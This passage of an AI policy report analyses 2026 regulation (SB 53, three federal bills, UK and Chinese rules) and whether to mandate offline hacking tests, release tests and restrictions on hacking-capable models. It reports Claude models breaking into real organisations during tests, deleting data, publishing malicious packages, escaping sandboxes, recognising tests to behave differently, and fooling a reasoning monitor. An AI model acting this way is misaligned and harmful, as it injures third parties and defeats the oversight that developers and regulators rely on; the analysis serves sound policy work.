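*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law should generate the evidence that later policy needs. After eleven months, outsiders can see little of that evidence. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

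That summary may also be thin, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly. An incident qualifies if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

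A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins of summer 2026, so the first and third conditions do not apply, and the damage seems far too small to meet the second. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer, and Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it covered. The break-ins, the year's most informative failures, were therefore probably not reportable in California, and New York has adopted the same definition.

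The FAA's counts of engine shutdowns were useful because they included the many that hurt nobody. If a law requires reports only of disasters, the regulator gets almost no data until one happens. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have partly fixed this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the bill's definition of an incident did not require actual harm, although it left out models that deceive their developers. Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

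Developers can use different tests and thresholds in the risk assessments they publish under SB 53, so a regulator cannot easily compare one company's models with another's. The law also does not require anyone to check after release whether an assessment was right. OpenAI's researchers learned how well their tests predicted misbehaviour only by comparing their forecasts with real use.

These disclosures deserve more trust than voluntary ones because a developer now breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it does so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A regulator could use the frameworks to find out which companies promise less than their rivals or to investigate a broken promise, but not yet to decide which test result should stop a release.

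### Three bills in Congress

The federal government has so far relied mostly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The Commerce Department withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's models at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House task force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

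By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would replace this with binding law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
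|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Government approval | A model that meets government safety standards |
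| What the regulator would decide | How to evaluate models | How to evaluate models | The standards themselves, and any limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

The bills specify who may stop a model but largely leave officials to decide when. This is reasonable while the science is changing, and since *Loper Bright* an agency needs such powers written into statute. But how strict the rules are in practice would depend heavily on who runs the Commerce Department.

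Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would write the most into statute. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would have covered the summer's break-ins. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing office, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

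Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months. If the new Congress passed it on its first day, January 3, 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. But 18 months is rather short for an agency that has to write safety standards. European standards bodies have published only one in more than three years, and CAISI has little money.

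In an emergency before then, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) limits this power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Developers would have no detailed standard to meet during those 18 months, much as in 2026, but the government would at least have a stated legal basis for acting and a stated condition for when it could act. Incident reporting does not depend on finished safety standards, so Congress could require it sooner. Reports from the first year would then help officials write the standards.

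None of the bills is likely to pass soon in its present form. Pending bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. If Trump vetoed one and everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

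### Overriding the states

Until recently, most federal plans would have stopped states from acting as well. In December 2025, after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" ones and consider withholding some funds from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors of both parties objected. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said "an executive order can't block states".

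The most serious attempt in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, released in June 2026. It would have required audits twice a year and allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day. A three-year ban, which Congress could renew, would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the draft would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

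Obernolte and Trahan then moved the safety provisions into the first version of the FRONTIER Act. That bill would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Like the other two bills, Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte does not formally sponsor it. As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

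Salib argued in 2025 that Congress could safely wait to override state AI laws, because it could still do so if conflicts among them began to cause trouble. So far the states have copied one another's laws, which supports this argument. The conflicts may grow once New York adds reporting rules and Illinois begins its audits. California and New York have prepared for that by letting their agencies accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of the state's own.

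Salib also predicted that Congress would not pass an AI safety law any time soon, and that people who rejected a state bill in the hope of a better federal one would get neither. He was right about Congress but too optimistic about New York, where the safeguards he had defended were dropped during the governor's review.

### Britain waits for agreement

In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government set out one of the clearest policies of waiting to legislate. In its response to a consultation on AI regulation, it wrote that every country would need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured". Until then, existing regulators would apply broad principles in their own fields, and what is now the AI Security Institute would study the most advanced models.

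The Labour government elected that July promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June 2025 the paper reported that ministers would delay it by at least another year to prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright.

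On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

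Britain originally waited for facts, and it paid for research to establish them. But the government never defined what a mature understanding would be, so no finding could oblige it to act. Its later reasons for waiting concerned American policy, copyright and diplomacy, and more research on dangerous models would not remove them. Seeking agreement first makes sense for limits that might drive developers abroad, but it is a weaker reason to delay incident reporting, which California already requires of the same companies. Meanwhile, the institute depends on developers' cooperation to test their models before release.

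### China's binding rules on content

China has moved faster than Britain or the US Congress, mainly by regulating one use of AI at a time. It has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022, on deepfakes and similar synthetic media since January 2023, and on public chatbots and image generators since August 2023. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

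The 2023 measures are called "interim" but contain no date for review. Officials revised them before they took effect. The April draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. In the final version, published three months later, officials asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

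China's standard for that assessment has numerical pass marks, which the American state laws lack. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The authorities could set these figures early because they already knew what they wanted to prohibit, starting with political content, and could count how often it appeared. The same figures would be far too lax for preventing help with weapons, since a model could answer one forbidden question in twenty and still pass.

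The 2023 measures also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. They therefore omit much of what SB 53 requires companies to assess, such as the risk that a model escapes its developer's control during internal use. A general AI law could fill the gap. China's cabinet put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. On November 3, 2026, the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards would have to cover development and internal testing, which China's existing rules on public services do not cover.

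## Three current AI questions: what to bind and what to leave open

Lawmakers in late 2026 face three AI questions that depend heavily on facts. Should developers keep their model-testing systems off the internet? Should a model have to pass a safety test before release? Should the law limit who may use a model with strong hacking skills? The table applies the same five questions to each proposed rule.

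| | Keep test systems offline | Require a passed test before release | Restrict models with strong hacking skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? | Limited so far, but outsiders suffer it and cannot get leaked data back | Possibly catastrophic, and a developer cannot recall published weights | Serious; a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot undo an attack |
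| How soon will the facts arrive? | Within months | Nobody knows | Within months, but they soon change again |
| Will they arrive without a duty to produce them? | Not reliably, because victims may not notice | Only partly, because developers hold the records of use | Partly, if developers give outside testers access |
| Would the rule's wording survive a change in the facts? | Yes | Not if it names one test | Not if it names a score |
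| Can officials undo the rule? | Easily | With difficulty, once the public and companies rely on official passes | Quickly if it is an order, slowly if it is a statute |

### Break-ins during tests

Developers measure a model's hacking skills by telling it to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. A contractor, Irregular, had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

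In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

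In its September report, Anthropic blames all four incidents on the open internet connection and two faults in the models: they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task. The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented them all. A source gave Axios a slightly different account in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), saying that the test systems had internet access to make the results realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. If so, the companies needed to agree on a procedure as well as configure the systems correctly.

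Isolation would not have prevented every incident of the summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test system through a flaw nobody knew about.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and then asked outside testers to run them offline by default and check the isolation before each test. It allows exceptions for tests that need the internet if the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that strays from its assigned targets.

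In October the company reported milder problems in other kinds of tests and in its staff's use of Claude. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real government forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others.

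### Should the law keep tests offline?

The best argument for a binding rule is that the people at risk have no say in the tests and may never learn of the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in the first three incidents had noticed the break-in before Anthropic told them. The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months, and Anthropic found the police tip more than two months after Claude sent it. Anthropic began searching its records only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose, and California's reporting law probably would not have covered the break-ins anyway.

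The best argument for waiting is that isolation makes tests less realistic. Many customers use AI agents on the web, so a developer that never tests its models there may miss faults that customers then discover. A model may also recognise a test more easily when the system is isolated. Anthropic has also already cut the connection without a law, although neither it nor its competitors are required to follow that policy.

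In the author's judgement, governments should now require by law that hacking tests run offline by default when the developer has switched off a model's usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, so tests without such safeguards deserve the strictest treatment. A tester who needs a live connection should have to name the permitted targets, watch the run in real time, be able to stop it, and tell anyone whose systems the model enters.

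The monitoring should cover the model's network activity as well as its written reasoning. An Anthropic monitor that reads this reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

An agency should specify how to isolate a system in guidance it can revise, since the OpenAI escape suggests that the methods will have to improve. For ordinary web tests with the safeguards on, a duty to report incidents is enough for now, because the known harm was small and a general ban could deprive developers of useful evidence. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the October cases when the company tried them, but nobody yet knows how well they will work on cases their designers have not seen.

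### Models that recognise a test

Developers and government testers report that recent models often recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test understates the danger.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of test prompts. Its measured rate would then be 0.1%. On 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, it would have a 59% chance of giving no dangerous help, compared with about 0.5% if it recognised none of them. Using ten times as many prompts would compensate for this, but if the model recognises every prompt, adding more won't reveal the problem.

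Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may be more willing to attack when it knows nobody will be hurt. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model could solve its task only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, but only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. They might attack less often if they thought the target was real.

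Anthropic also reran parts of the original incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already accepted that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A regulator therefore can't correct for test recognition by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

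The choice of test situation also matters. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500, yet Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs of the simulation. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined an unsolvable task with mixed signals about whether the model's surroundings were real, and their results did not indicate that misbehaviour could be this severe. A low average across many tests would have hidden a high rate in the situation that mattered.

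### A legal failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to make a test legally meaningful. Public authorities would make the value judgement by setting an acceptable failure rate and defining the situations in which it applies. Engineers would then sample the system's behaviour and calculate an upper limit on its true failure rate, without needing to see how it works inside.

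Researchers tested the method on small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where they could also calculate the exact answer, and its estimates were within 1% of that answer. Levy and Perl's own demonstration uses an automatic braking system for cars. But the method treats failures as random accidents and does not measure how well a system resists deliberate attacks. It also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, which Levy and Perl concede is not always true.

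Unlike a braking system, a language model might behave differently because it is being tested. If it does, the calculated limit would describe only its behaviour in tests and could be far too low for ordinary use.

### How to check the test itself

The most direct check is to compare forecasts made before release with how the model behaves in use, as OpenAI's researchers did with the GPT-5 series. Regulators can rely on this check only if the law gives them or an auditor access to the developer's records.

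Testers can also check whether a test detects a fault planted on purpose. Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations that drew on the summer's incidents, this model misbehaved more severely than the company's ordinary models, so testers could use the simulations to tell a badly trained model from a better one. A harder trial would include models trained to hide their faults, and the testers would not know which models were faulty.

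Researchers can change the clues about whether a situation is real, as Anthropic did with the incident records. If the results change a lot, the test partly measures whether the model treats the situation as real. Finally, a test should identify models known to have done harm. Anthropic's simulation does this for Mythos 5, but the company designed it after the incident, so that result is weak evidence that the simulation would detect a new kind of failure.

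### Should a pass be a condition of release?

The strongest argument for a binding pass mark is that some mistakes would be permanent, especially if a developer published the weights of a dangerous model. Even a poor test would stop some of those models. If a bad result has no consequence, the developer can release the model anyway.

However, an official pass could lead the public to trust a model that passed only because it recognised the test. Developers would also have a reason to train models for whichever test the law named, which would make its results less informative. No one knows how long a regulator would have to wait for a better test. Anthropic says that designing tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

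The author's judgement depends on whether a test measures ability or behaviour. A model can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks, so completing a realistic simulated attack shows that it has the ability to attack, whether or not it recognised the test. The law should therefore require safeguards before release when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability. Failure to complete the attack is much weaker evidence, so it should not certify the model as safe. The part of the specimen clause that would let a pass lift a restriction should take effect only after the test has survived checks of the kind described above.

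Developers should have to test how their models behave, including whether a model will break rules to finish a task. They should also have to report the results and let an outsider compare them with the model's behaviour after release. These tests should not have a legal pass mark yet, but a regulator could add one once a test has predicted the behaviour of several models from more than one company.

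### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it did not plan to make this model generally available. It hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

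Government testers confirmed that the model was unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended organisation.

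Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, looking separately at exploiting known flaws and finding new ones. At exploiting known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

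By then the policy had changed. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and stated that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had the safeguards needed for general release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted users receive, but sends certain risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this limited Fable 5 to about the same performance as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

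The US government then imposed its own restriction on June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also doubted that any developer could currently make safeguards that nobody could bypass. The order also hurt defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among security companies, which had just begun to experiment with the models. The government lifted the controls on June 30, but Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 returned only to US-based organisations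 that the government had approved.

### How an April rule would have aged

If Congress had passed a law in April that let only vetted organisations use models with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, the law would have kept Fable 5 off the market in June. Fable 5's safeguards reduced its usable hacking ability to about that of a model already on sale, so Congress would have had to amend the law within ten weeks or keep blocking a product over a danger the developer had largely dealt with.

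A law based on a test score would have had a different problem. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on several of the tests people first used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those tests could hardly show how far apart the two models were, so researchers needed harder ones.

A fixed score also falls behind quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time they take people. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the newer rate, a threshold that matched the best model in April would be less than a third of the best model's level by December. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted.

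A more durable law would require a developer to restrict a model with strong hacking skills until the developer showed that the model, with its safeguards on, gave attackers little more help than models already available. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to restrict Mythos Preview in April and could have released Fable 5 in June by presenting its evidence. The government and the company would also have had a specific question to settle on June 12, namely whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

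This wording is weak because "already available" covers more with every release, including releases by reckless developers and those in other countries. AISI found that the best models with published weights were four to five months behind the leading ones on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025, although it warned that this might not hold for jumps as large as Mythos Preview. Restricting a model protects few people once anyone can download an equally capable one.

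A restriction therefore mainly gives people more time to repair software. That time can be valuable, because Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and the company reported that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them.

### Should hacking ability trigger a restriction?

The case for waiting is stronger here than it may look. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any legal duty to do so, and in April a legislature would have had to rely heavily on the company's claims about the model. Defenders also need these models, and a slow licensing office could leave them exposed. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the most advanced hacking abilities to protect themselves. However, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls for urgent government action, arguing that such models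 threaten national security. Anthropic also expected that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards.

In the author's judgement, legislators should make restricted release a binding duty now but leave the threshold to an agency. The agency should review the threshold at least every six months, because AISI's estimate of the pace of progress nearly doubled in three months. It should judge a model with its safeguards on if the developer hosts it, but without safeguards if the developer plans to publish the weights, because people who run the model on their own computers can leave out safeguards like Fable 5's.

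Each restriction should come with written reasons and a statement of what the developer must show to have it lifted. The June order had neither when Anthropic received it. A restriction should also lapse once equally capable models are freely available, unless the agency can explain what the restriction still protects.
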